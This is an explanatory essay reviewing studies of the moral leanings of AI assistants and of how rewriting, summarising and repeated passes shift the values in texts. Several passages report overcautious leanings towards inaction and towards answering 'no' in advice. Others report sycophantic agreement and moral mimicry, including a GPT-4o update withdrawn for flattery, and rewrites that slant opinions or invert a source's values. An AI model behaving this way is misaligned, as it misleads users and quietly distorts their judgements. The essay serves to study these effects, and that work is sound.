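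Quotations explain part of the loss. They made up 9% of the articles' text but contained 16% of the moral words. Articles averaged 4.3 quotations, and plain summaries averaged 1.2. A journalist cutting a report to 200 words would probably drop quotations too. Liscio and colleagues did not collect summaries by people, so their experiment can't show whether the model loses more moral language than a person would. People do not reliably preserve such language either. In the chain experiments with short vignettes, they preserved moral versions of a story no better than accidental ones.

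Rewriting at full length can also weaken the traces that a person's values leave in their writing. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) report evidence of this in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*. They used Facebook posts by 2,691 people who had also filled in a questionnaire about moral foundations, a psychological scheme that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They had three models (GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3) rewrite the posts in response to ordinary requests, such as to rephrase a text or improve its grammar, and then checked whether people's word choices still reflected their questionnaire answers.

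Some links between people's moral concerns and their word use survived rewriting. People who cared more about purity used more religious words, with a correlation of 0.206 before rewriting and 0.211 after it, where 1 would be a perfect match. People who cared more about loyalty still wrote more about family. But of the 13 links that Sourati and colleagues highlight, seven were no longer statistically significant after rewriting. That count overstates the loss. One of the seven, the link between loyalty and words about friends, fell only from 0.075 to 0.060, and even before rewriting it explained only about half a percent of the variation between people.

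A test that used all the words in a text gives a better idea of the effect's size. The researchers trained classifiers to predict from people's original posts whether they scored high or low on each moral foundation. The classifiers' accuracy score was 0.640 on the original posts and 0.578 on the rewritten ones, while guessing would have scored 0.521. Rewriting removed about half of the classifiers' advantage over guessing. Classifiers that predicted age, gender, personality or party also did worse, so the models seem to have obscured individual differences in general, not only moral ones.

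When the classifiers erred, they tended to attribute rewritten posts to people with stronger moral concerns than the real authors had. In a separate set of speeches from the US Congress, they tended to misclassify Republicans as Democrats. Rewriting evidently did more than remove moral content. But the classifiers were trained on unedited writing, so their errors may reflect a more formal style rather than a difference in values.

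Sourati and colleagues conclude that the models preserved the core meaning of the texts, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models alter it. The disagreement is partly about measurement. Sourati and colleagues rely mainly on a score for how similar each rewrite is to its original, and 87% of the scores were above 0.95 out of 1. The score is based on the whole text, so changing a single judgement barely affects it. For example, swapping "benefits" and "drawbacks" in an essay about cars would reverse its argument while changing very few words.

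Sourati and colleagues had no human rewriters for comparison. A ghostwriter would probably hide some of the client's moral outlook too.

### Replacement of values

A rewrite can shift the opinion a text expresses without adding or removing any explicit moral claim. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and atheism. They instructed the models to preserve the voice and meaning of the person's text. To measure any shift, they used automatic classifiers to score every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), then subtracted the original's score from the new version's.

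Most of the differences had a consistent direction, whereas random errors would have averaged out to about zero. Models from different companies largely agreed on the direction. For example, when Google's Gemma 3 improved existing posts, it moved them towards support for abortion and feminism and away from support for atheism. Tsirtsis and colleagues left out rewrites that switched sides, reasoning that users would be unlikely to publish them, so their main results describe changes in how strongly a post supports or opposes something. The direction of these changes correlated only moderately (0.41) with the opinions that the models express when asked directly.

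Some of the effect may come from tone. If a model makes every post sound more enthusiastic, a classifier might count the enthusiasm as support for the topic. That would not explain the shift against atheism, or why the bias moved in the expected direction when the researchers told the models to adopt a political viewpoint. A more serious gap is that the study has no comparison with human editors, who might also push strangers' posts towards their own views when polishing them.

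A company can also create or remove a moral slant by changing a single sentence in its AI's instructions. The social network X offers a button that has its AI model, Grok, explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced this feature from X's published instructions and applied it to 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against. When a post favoured abortion rights, 35% of the statements that Grok supplied as context supported the post's position, compared with more than half when a post opposed them. X had instructed the model to challenge mainstream narratives. Without that instruction, the difference between the two kinds of post was no longer statistically significant.

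Peer review allows a closer comparison between AI and people than most studies of moral texts do, because both review the same papers. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 9,000 papers submitted to a large machine learning conference, each with one review by a person and one that a detection program attributed entirely to AI. The two sets of reviews reflected different standards. The AI reviews were more than twice as likely to bring up whether others could reproduce the work, while the human reviews were 58% more likely to criticise a lack of clarity. The AI reviews also had slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13. However, scientific standards aren't moral values, these reviews were new texts rather than rewrites, and reviewers who hand the job to an AI may differ from those who don't.

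The most drastic replacements on record come from a model that is no longer in use. In 2021, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, 2026) tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3, before the company had done much fine-tuning, the further training that shapes how an assistant answers. The researchers came from several countries and chose texts whose values they knew well and expected to clash with common American views. They had GPT-3 summarise each text several times and discussed as a group whether the summaries kept its values.

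One text that Johnson and colleagues tested was the statement of principles in Australia's firearms legislation, which treats gun ownership as a privilege that public safety overrides. Four of the six summaries kept this idea reasonably well. Another was instead a warning that the government would eventually confiscate all firearms and end the right to self-defence, and it included a call for Australians to contact their representatives. In another test, the philosopher Simone de Beauvoir's ironic account of men who want a woman to resist before she submits became dating advice based on the claim that women are attracted to dangerous men. Johnson and colleagues found altered values in six of nine summaries of that passage, ten of twenty summaries of a speech in which Angela Merkel defended Germany's duty to refugees, and most of the twelve summaries of a French government text on secularism.

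These results are less surprising given how GPT-3 worked. Without much fine-tuning, a language model mainly continues a text in ways that are likely given its training data. About 93% of that data was in English, and much of it was American. In such data, a passage about strict gun laws might well be followed by a protest against them. The appeal to contact representatives reads more like an online petition than a summary. Present-day assistants are trained extensively to follow instructions, so the rates from 2021 are weak evidence of how often they would make such errors. The researchers also picked the texts by hand and looked for striking cases, so the rates don't even apply to GPT-3's summaries in general.

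Documents from the United Nations seemed to resist this drift. Johnson and colleagues judged that seven of eight summaries preserved the values of an article on women's rights in marriage and family life. They suggest that a text negotiated by many countries may be harder to shift towards any one culture's values, either because it combines several outlooks or because its careful wording leaves little to reinterpret. The evidence for this is thin. One of the summaries they apparently counted as faithful declared abortion a human right, although the excerpt mentions only the right to decide the number and spacing of one's children. Their second example was a passage from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, about the duty to limit AI's environmental damage. Several summaries of it praised AI as a tool against climate change, which shifts the emphasis from a duty to an opportunity.

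People also replace what is foreign to them. In the work that introduced the transmission chain, Frederic Bartlett had English readers retell a Native American story, and they turned canoes into boats and dropped or explained away the supernatural events. An American summarising Australia's gun law from memory might likewise drift towards the American debate, but an Australian would probably drift towards Australian ideas, and a French reader of de Beauvoir towards French ones. GPT-3, by contrast, leaned towards American ideas whoever was using it.

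## What moral leanings do AI assistants bring?

Later assistants have gone through much more fine-tuning than GPT-3 had in 2021, but their moral judgements still differ from people's in consistent ways. Researchers usually study these differences by giving models the questionnaires and dilemmas that psychologists use with people.

The answers are only an indirect guide to how a model would edit Teresa's letter, because models' stated opinions only partly match the direction of their edits. The answers are a better guide to how a model would give advice, because a user who wants advice is asking for the assistant's judgement.

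### Which wrongs models rate as worse

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compares models' moral priorities with people's. Kirgis had 21 models from six developers rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Most of the acts violate a single moral foundation, such as care (a teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway) or loyalty (an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year). Kirgis then compared the models' ratings with those that a representative sample of Americans had given in a study published in 2015.

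The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did. On average, however, they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as worse than the Americans had, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less bad. The gap was largest for loyalty. Teresa's accusation against Marco is mostly about loyalty, so an assistant with this profile would probably treat it as less serious than many people would, and give more weight to the hurt his absence caused her.

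The models differed by developer. OpenAI's gave disloyalty especially low severity ratings. The newer and more capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were furthest from the American sample overall, while those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer. Only Meta's and xAI's models rated breaches of mere convention, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone, at least as severely as people did.

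Almost every developer's larger, more capable models were further from the human ratings than its smaller ones. But *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which larger models matched people's moral and political values more closely. The trend may therefore depend on which models and questions researchers choose.

Kirgis suggests that the models' low ratings for disloyalty could be a side effect of training for honesty, since loyalty often requires people to keep quiet about something true. The employee who jokes about his company's bad year is disloyal partly because he is frank. Nobody has tested this explanation. Americans' views may also have changed since 2015, which could explain part of the gap.

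The wording of the questions could also cause errors. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices could change when the experimenters merely relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up. Kirgis asked for ratings on a scale rather than a choice between two labelled cases, but used only one wording. Still, the wording could explain the whole pattern only if it affected six developers' models in much the same way. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) tested 15 models on utilitarian dilemmas and also found consistent preferences, which differed from those of both ordinary people and scholars.

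### Whose values the answers resemble

China's government requires models developed there to embed socialist values, so one might expect Chinese models to answer like Chinese people. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* with ten Chinese and ten American models. The models answered a 36-item questionnaire about moral foundations and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. The researchers also had answers to the questionnaire from about 500 people in each country, and to the survey questions from more than 2,000 in each.

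In a study by Haslett and colleagues, all 20 models answered both a moral foundations questionnaire and a values survey more like Americans than like Chinese people. The researchers measured how closely each model's pattern of high and low ratings matched each person's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The average match was higher for Americans by about 0.18 on the questionnaire and 0.30 on the values survey, even though the researchers compared Chinese participants with answers the models gave in Chinese. The gap on the values survey was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones.

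Much of the gap comes from specific questions. The models and the American participants gave high ratings to statements about care, while Chinese participants gave them only average ratings. The models and Americans also rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable.

The moral foundations questionnaire doesn't separate Chinese and American participants well. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants. The values survey separates the two groups as expected, so its larger gap is the better evidence. An earlier comparison by Xuelin Liu and colleagues found that two Chinese models gave more collectivist answers than two American ones, but its only human participants were 30 Chinese students.

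Asking in another language changed the answers only slightly. When the questions were in the language of a participant's country, the model's match with that person's answers rose by 0.017 on the moral foundations questionnaire and 0.042 on the values survey. Telling the model that it came from the participant's country raised the match by similar amounts, 0.014 and 0.038. Haslett and colleagues describe a study by Meltem Aksoy in which models unexpectedly rated care, loyalty and purity higher in Western languages such as English and French than in Chinese or Japanese. They also cite evidence that newer, larger models answer ethical dilemmas more consistently across languages. This makes the models more predictable, but it also gives speakers of different languages advice with the same leaning.

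Assistants also have to estimate what other people value. Someone in Toronto might ask how a family in Morocco would regard a son who missed a funeral, then use the answer to decide what to write to them. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, compared such estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. Their full paper, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

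*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that researchers asked several GPT models how the average person in each country would answer each survey question. The models overestimated the strength of people's moral concerns in countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They also underestimated concern for equality and purity in most countries. They still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations when the researchers questioned the models in local languages and compared the answers with new surveys of 4,666 people in nine countries. The main survey took place online and may have overrepresented educated people with international contacts. If such people hold more Western views than others in their countries, the true errors could be larger.

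A model could make these errors about other people's values without favouring any values itself, but the errors could still affect what people pass on. If the assistant tells the man in Toronto that his Moroccan relatives care less about ritual duties than they do, he may leave the subject out of his letter.

### Inaction and the answer "no"

Suppose Teresa has finished her letter to Marco and asks an assistant whether she should send it. If it answers "no", the letter stays unsent. But if she has already scheduled the letter for tomorrow and asks whether she should cancel it, "no" means that Marco will receive it. An assistant that answers "no" to both questions favours leaving things as they are and has no consistent view on whether Marco should read the letter.

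People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm allowed by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found a stronger version in language models. They gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and to four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices at work, and in these the models recommended inaction more often than people did. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, and in these the models were more altruistic than people.

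The models were more altruistic when helping others required no action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person who hates a job that helps many people. Human participants asked such questions chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it required none.

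Two further experiments, with 474 and 491 people, showed that most of the models were also biased towards the word "no". Rewording a question so that "no" favoured the opposite action could reverse a model's advice. In dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, rewording shifted answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points among people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points among the models.

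AI assistants' preference for inaction exaggerates a human leaning, so it could push advice further in a direction that people already favour. Their bias towards answering "no" has almost no human counterpart, and its moral effect depends on how questions are worded. The effects would cancel out if people asked "Should I confront him?" as often as "Should I let it go?". But people probably ask more often about the action they are considering, in which case this bias would also discourage action.

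A newer test, *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), covers more models. It has 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions, like the two questions about Teresa's letter. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer. In the first version, a friend is ready to end its suffering if the driver says so. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver stops him. Lee and colleagues count a model as biased towards inaction in a dilemma only if it answers "no" to both versions. The rates vary widely among their 13 models, as the results for six of them show.

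| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Lee and colleagues compared two sizes of model in three model families, and the larger model had the lower rate of inaction each time. Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured action in both versions more often than inaction in both, so the leaning isn't universal. GPT-4o was among the models that Cheung and colleagues tested, yet it had the lowest rate of inaction of the 13 models in Lee and colleagues' study. The size of the bias evidently depends on the dilemmas and on how researchers measure it.

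Two features of the test make the rates hard to interpret. First, "no" always means inaction, so the test can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Second, Lee and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, keeping only dilemmas on which a model playing five kinds of moral philosopher gave conflicting answers. On dilemmas drawn at random from the larger pool, the average rate for the eight models in the main experiment was about 17%, compared with 30% on the chosen ones. The study also had no human participants, so only Cheung and colleagues' work supports the claim that models have more of this bias than people.

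Simple instructions changed the rates substantially. When Lee and colleagues asked the eight models to think step by step, the average rate of inaction in both versions fell from 30% to 14%, but the rate of action in both versions rose from 6% to 14%. When they asked for a tentative answer followed by the best argument against it, the rate of inaction rose to 40%. A leaning that varies this much with the instructions would influence moral ideas less steadily than disgust does.

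### Agreement with the user

The leanings described so far matter less if an assistant simply agrees with whoever is using it, a habit researchers call sycophancy. Teresa's assistant might tell her that Marco behaved selfishly, while Marco's tells him he had no real choice about the trip.

A simple formula shows how agreement weakens an assistant's influence. Let u be the user's judgement, a the judgement the assistant would give without knowing the user's view, and p the pull per pass, the fraction of the distance between them that the assistant's reply covers:

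reply = u + p(a − u)

Suppose Teresa rates Marco's fault at 8 out of 10, Marco rates it at 2, and the assistant would rate it at 4. If p is 1, both hear 4. If p is 0.25, Teresa hears 7 and Marco hears 2.5, so they remain almost as far apart as before. If p is 0, the assistant repeats each person's own opinion and has no pull. A friend would probably also have sided with Teresa to some extent, but would have brought the ordinary human leanings that an echoing assistant lacks.

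Most of the surveys above measure only a, because their questions don't include a user's opinion for the model to agree with. They therefore probably overstate how strongly an assistant pulls users toward its own leanings in conversations where users make their views clear. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that models change the moral reasons they give to suit the apparent political identity of the person asking, which the original study called "moral mimicry."

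Such adaptation has limits. In experiments by Haslett and colleagues, a model told to answer as a Chinese person still answered more like an American. Giving a model an identity is different from telling it a user's opinion, but the result suggests that models can adjust to a context without losing their underlying leanings.

Some of the bias towards "no" may come from models flattering the user. According to 404 Media, one version of the Reddit questions asked whether the user was in the wrong for doing something, and the other asked whether the user would be in the wrong for not doing it, so a "no" reassures the user in both cases. However, flattery can't easily explain why models also favoured "no" in dilemmas that did not ask them to judge the user.

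Developers can change how readily an assistant agrees with users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it, because the update had made the model too flattering and agreeable. An assistant's influence on users' moral views can therefore change even if its own moral judgements stay the same.

### Training text and fine-tuning

Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the text on the web is in English. This may give English speakers' values a large influence on a model wherever its developer is based. Some companies also train their models on the output of other companies' models, which could pass on moral leanings. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek did this with the output of GPT models.

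Yu and colleagues looked for moral concepts inside models before and after fine-tuning. They compared seven models that had only learned to predict text with the fine-tuned version of each. A model's internal representation of a text, like an embedding, can be treated as a point in space. For each moral foundation, the researchers averaged the points for short stories about that foundation and subtracted the average for contrasting stories:

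v = average of h (stories about care) − average of h (contrasting stories)

The model's internal representation of a story is h, and v is a direction that should correspond to care. Researchers checked this using Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. Posts about care should lie further along v than other posts. The directions for all five foundations separated the posts in this way in all seven models without fine-tuning. The models had therefore formed distinct representations of loyalty, authority and purity, as well as care and fairness, from text alone.

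Fine-tuning then changed these representations differently across models. It made care stand out more in a small Llama model and purity in a Mistral model, and it made a small Qwen model separate all five foundations less clearly. A large Llama model hardly changed.

The researchers also tested whether the directions affect what a model writes. They added a multiple of v to the model's internal representation while it answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding v reliably raised the model's scores for that foundation, and subtracting it lowered them. Fine-tuning made the Llama and Mistral models easier to steer this way and the Qwen models harder.

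A model can represent loyalty clearly and still rate disloyalty as a minor fault, so these results don't show that fine-tuning makes models value care over loyalty. The evidence does suggest that fine-tuning starts from a broad set of moral concepts and changes how strongly each one influences the model's answers. If so, developers could give loyalty more weight without teaching a model what it is.

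The clearest evidence that fine-tuning creates a particular leaning concerns omission bias, a preference for inaction. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both a strong omission bias and a bias towards "no". Neither bias appeared in the version trained only to predict text or in the one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. All three began as the same model, so chatbot training probably caused the biases, at least in this model family.

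Developers often fine-tune assistants on people's ratings of individual answers. A rater who sees one cautious reply may find it sensible, and won't notice that the model would have given the opposite advice if the user had worded the question differently. The researcher Maximilian Maier concludes that these ratings are not enough to detect such biases.

The emphasis on care could have a similar origin. Haslett and colleagues point out that developers commonly train assistants to be harmless, and that avoiding harm is close to what psychologists mean by care. This would explain why Chinese and American models gave similarly high ratings to statements about care. Harmlessness training is a weaker explanation for the models' tolerance of casual sex, unless harm to others is the main thing that makes an act wrong, which is a contested moral view.

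### Written principles and new releases

Developers also write down how they want their assistants to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for this. In an earlier revision, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI wanted its models to answer politically or culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". That aim may help explain why heavy users of AI produced neutral essays, though nobody has tested the connection.

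Some of the aims that shape AI assistants are commercial. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. A company's concern about lawsuits can influence every copy of its assistant in the same direction, whereas people who pass on moral ideas have differing worries about their reputations.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness comes first, and OpenAI's models are to serve what people value within limits the company sets. This leaves room for a user such as Teresa, who values family duty. However, the five values include care and avoiding harm but not group loyalty, purity or respect for tradition. A model that followed the document closely might therefore respect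 Teresa's view of her son but still bring up his feelings more readily than the family's standing.

Anthropic trains its models with written principles that it calls a constitution. Kirgis expected this to make Anthropic's models respond more strongly to fairness and loyalty than OpenAI's. OpenAI's models did give especially low ratings to disloyalty, but the study can't show that the written principles caused the difference, because the two companies' models also differ in training data and many other ways.

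If Nichols is right about disgust, some human leanings change slowly, if at all. But a developer can change an assistant's leanings for all its users at once by fine-tuning a new version, or even by editing its instructions, as X did with Grok.

In the ratings that Kirgis collected, newer and larger models from most developers leaned more towards care, fairness and liberty and less towards loyalty and authority. If shared training text and similar fine-tuning methods cause this, the leaning could persist through many releases, though any one developer could depart from it.

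## What happens when AI output is passed on many times?

An assistant may change a text so little that nobody would object to the edit, yet many such edits can add up. Suppose readers rate the blame in Teresa's letter at 8 out of 10, and an assistant's edits lean towards a rating of 3. If the pull per pass is 2%, the first edit lowers the rating only from 8 to 7.9. After n passes at a pull of p, the letter has covered this fraction of the original distance:

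1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each pass covers 2% of the remaining distance (p = 0.02), then 50 passes (n = 50) cover 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of the original distance, and the rating falls to 4.8. A stronger pull covers the same distance in far fewer passes.

| Pull per pass | After 1 pass | After 5 passes | After 20 passes | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99% |
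| 30% | 30% | 83% | over 99% | over 99% |

Testing a single edit would reveal a 30% pull but could easily miss a 2% pull. The weaker pull matters only if the same content passes through an assistant many times. Few private letters go through more than two or three times, but a popular argument or news story may go through dozens of times as people summarise, translate and repost it.

The calculation assumes that each pass moves the text the same fraction of the remaining distance toward the same point. A real model might instead change a text once and then leave it alone, or keep changing it without converging. Researchers can test this by repeatedly feeding a model's output back to it.

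### Summaries of summaries

Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran an early test with the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, using material from five earlier experiments with people (*Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, 2023). They asked ChatGPT to shorten each story, then to shorten its own summary, and so on for three steps, running five chains per experiment.

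ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people had. It kept about 12 percentage points more of the negative details than of the positive ones, and 32 points more of the social information than of the rest. The gap was widest for threats, such as a warning that a running shoe could cause sprained ankles. ChatGPT kept about 52 points more of these than of other statements. Details that fitted gender stereotypes had an advantage of only 6 points.

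One story included ambiguous acts, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft. The summaries mostly presented these acts negatively, as people's retellings had. This result is the most relevant to morality, because such a retelling can turn an innocent act into a wrong one.

An assistant's retellings can move an attractor only if its leanings differ from people's. Otherwise they just strengthen a pull that already exists. Even here, ChatGPT's leanings did not match people's exactly. It kept gossip better than other social information, while people had kept both equally well. In the early steps of their chains, people had also passed on more of the details that broke stereotypes, whereas ChatGPT favoured stereotypes from the start. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute its biases to its training text, which people wrote and which reflects their preferences. Later evidence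 that fine-tuning can create an omission bias suggests that training text is not the only cause.

Most of the change happened in the first summary, and the next two steps left the story largely unchanged. Further passes may still matter, because the instruction was to make the story shorter, and a text that is already short has little left to remove. Three steps are also too few to reveal a weak pull, since a pull of 2% per step would cover only about 6% of the distance.

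### Fifty passes

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran much longer chains in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They used six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama 3, and Mistral's 7B and Mixtral models) and 20 texts written by people (ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments). In each chain, a model had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. A fresh copy of the same model then received only the output and the same instruction, and so on for 50 passes. They ran every combination of model, text and task five times, which made 1,800 chains.

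Automatic tools scored each text on four properties: toxicity (rude or disrespectful language, from 0 to 1), positivity (from −1 to 1), difficulty and length. For each model, task and property, this gave Perez and colleagues 100 pairs of scores, one for the original text and one for the text after 50 passes. They fitted a straight line to the pairs:

final = I + s × initial

Here I is the line's intercept and s is its slope. If s is 0, every chain ends at the same score regardless of where it started, while if s is 1, the differences between the original texts remain in full.

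Now suppose that the final text starts another chain of 50 passes, and that the same line describes this chain too. An attractor is a score that such a chain leaves unchanged. Calling it A, we have A = I + s × A, and therefore:

A = I / (1 − s)

Subtracting A from both sides of the fitted line shows what happens to every other score:

final − A = s × (initial − A)

Each round of 50 passes multiplies the distance from the attractor by s. The distance shrinks if s is between −1 and 1, and shrinks faster the closer s is to 0. Perez and colleagues therefore define the attractor's strength as 1 − |s|, which is 0 if the starting point keeps its full influence and 1 if it has none.

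For example, suppose that I is 0.1 and s is 0.5 for toxicity. The attractor is then 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and its strength is 0.5. A text that starts at 0.9 is 0.7 above the attractor. Each round halves that distance, so the text is at 0.55 after one round and 0.375 after two.

If the pull per pass, p, is constant, s equals (1 − p)⁵⁰, so a strength of 0.5 corresponds to a pull of about 1.4% per pass. Strength therefore also depends on the length of the chain. A model with a 2% pull would have a strength of 0.64 in a chain of 50 passes but 0.18 in a chain of ten, so strengths measured in chains of different lengths aren't comparable.

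### What the chains converged on

All of the fitted lines had slopes between −1 and 1, so the formula gave an attractor in every case. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, which were stronger than those for positivity by somewhere between 0.13 and 0.36 on the scale from 0 to 1. Toxicity scores fell close to zero within a few passes. Most of the original texts were news articles and abstracts, which are rarely abusive, so the slope for toxicity depends heavily on a few comments. But Perez and colleagues saw similar results when they repeated the experiment on one model with 100 texts.

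Freer tasks produced stronger attractors. Attractors were 0.22 to 0.42 stronger for continuing a text than for rephrasing it, with the inspiration task in between. Part of this gap comes from the design of the continuation task, in which each copy passed on only its own continuation, so no copy after the first saw the original text. A further experiment with Llama 3 avoided this problem by asking for anything from "very minor" to "radical" changes to the text. Attractors were again stronger when the model had more freedom, except for length.

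A hostile message given to GPT-3.5 shows the difference between the tasks. The writer tells a former friend that he made a false accusation, refused to apologise and sneered at the writer's service in Vietnam, and then calls him a string of names. After 50 continuations, the text was a loving tribute to a dead friend. After 50 rounds of inspiration, it was a short essay on empathy and authentic relationships. After 50 rephrasings, it still made all three accusations against the friend, but with calmer criticism in place of the names. It also accused him of lacking empathy, which the original had not mentioned.

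Asking an assistant to improve a letter is close to asking it to rephrase, the task with the weakest attractors. If someone instead asks for a new post on the same theme, the model has more freedom, and less of the original will probably remain.

The attractors' positions also depended on the model. Texts grew shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and the small Llama model, and longer with Mixtral and GPT-4o mini. The small Llama model also had a less positive attractor than four of the other five models. When Perez and colleagues alternated it with Mistral's 7B model in the same chain, the chain's attractor was often, but not always, between those of the two models.

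The researchers tested the effect of fine-tuning by comparing two fine-tuned models with versions that had only learned to predict text. Fine-tuning raised the attractors for difficulty and lowered those for length. It hardly moved the attractors for toxicity and positivity, but it strengthened the pull towards low toxicity. A developer can therefore change how quickly the text in a chain drifts from its starting point while barely changing where it ends up.

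People who rate only single answers can miss such effects. In the inspiration task, Mistral's 7B model wrote less toxic texts than the small Llama model on the first pass, but after nine passes its texts were much more toxic than the Llama model's.

### Where a straight line misleads

The formula can produce an attractor at a point where no texts gather. Suppose positivity scores start evenly spread between −1 and 1, and texts that start below 0 all end at −0.5 while those that start above 0 all end at 0.5. The best straight line through these results has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.75. The formula then gives a single weak attractor at 0, with a strength of 0.25, even though the texts gathered at −0.5 and 0.5.

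Something like this happened in Perez and colleagues' experiment, where positivity scores ended in two clusters for both Llama models and in one for the others. If moral content split in the same way, mild criticism might turn into praise and harsher criticism into condemnation. A formula with a single attractor would wrongly represent this as a weak pull towards the middle.

A text may also never settle on one wording. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase sentences 15 times in succession. The wording soon began to alternate between two forms. One sentence described the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, as preventing 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". In the seventh paraphrase, the filibuster was a safeguard against "dominating the minority". In the eighth, it was a protection against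 "overpowering the minority", and the ninth repeated the seventh almost exactly.

The cycle persisted when Wang and colleagues switched between four models or four instructions along the chain. But their method made repetition more likely, because at each step they passed on the most probable of ten paraphrases. The wording can also cycle while the meaning stays the same. Both later versions of the filibuster sentence are about protecting a minority, so a reader would probably see the same moral message in them. If a moral score did alternate, Perez and colleagues' method would not detect it, because they fitted their line only to the texts after 50 passes, and a two-step cycle is at the same point after any even number of passes.

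Other studies find convergence in some cases but not in others. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from simulations and theory that repeatedly processed text can either diverge or fall into cycles. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes an experiment by Hintze and colleagues in which AI systems turned a text into an image, the image back into a text, and so on. All 700 chains converged on 12 kinds of image, even though the researchers varied how random the output was. Because there were 12 end points rather than one, a method that looks for a single attractor would describe this result badly.

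A more basic problem is that toxicity and positivity are not moral content. Teresa's sentence about Marco putting his job before his family contains no insults, so its toxicity score would be near zero before any assistant rewrote it, and the study's strongest attractor would predict no change. The study also used models from 2023 and 2024. No published study seems to have tracked blame, or the balance between care and loyalty, through a chain of AI rewrites this long. The nearest evidence comes from conversations between AIs.

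### Two AIs in conversation

Both sides of a conversation can see everything that came before, unlike the participants in a transmission chain, so the opening can influence the conversation for longer. But a conversation between two copies of a model still shows where the model's own tendencies lead when no person intervenes.

In May 2025 Anthropic published such an experiment with its model Claude Opus 4. It connected two copies, told them only that they could do as they liked, and recorded 200 conversations of 30 turns each. Between 90 and 100% of the conversations quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of the copies' own existence. The copies then thanked each other profusely, and by the end most conversations had moved to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or stretches of blank space. The word "love" appeared in 95% of the transcripts. Anthropic had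 not trained the model to do this, and the company called the end state the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites the writer Scott Alexander, who suggests that when two copies of a model talk, each replies to the other's warmth with slightly more of its own, so a small bias grows. If every message were 5% more effusive than the last, the sixtieth reply would be almost 19 times as effusive as the opening message. Unlike a pull that covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, this process takes larger steps over time and stops only when the language can become no more extreme.

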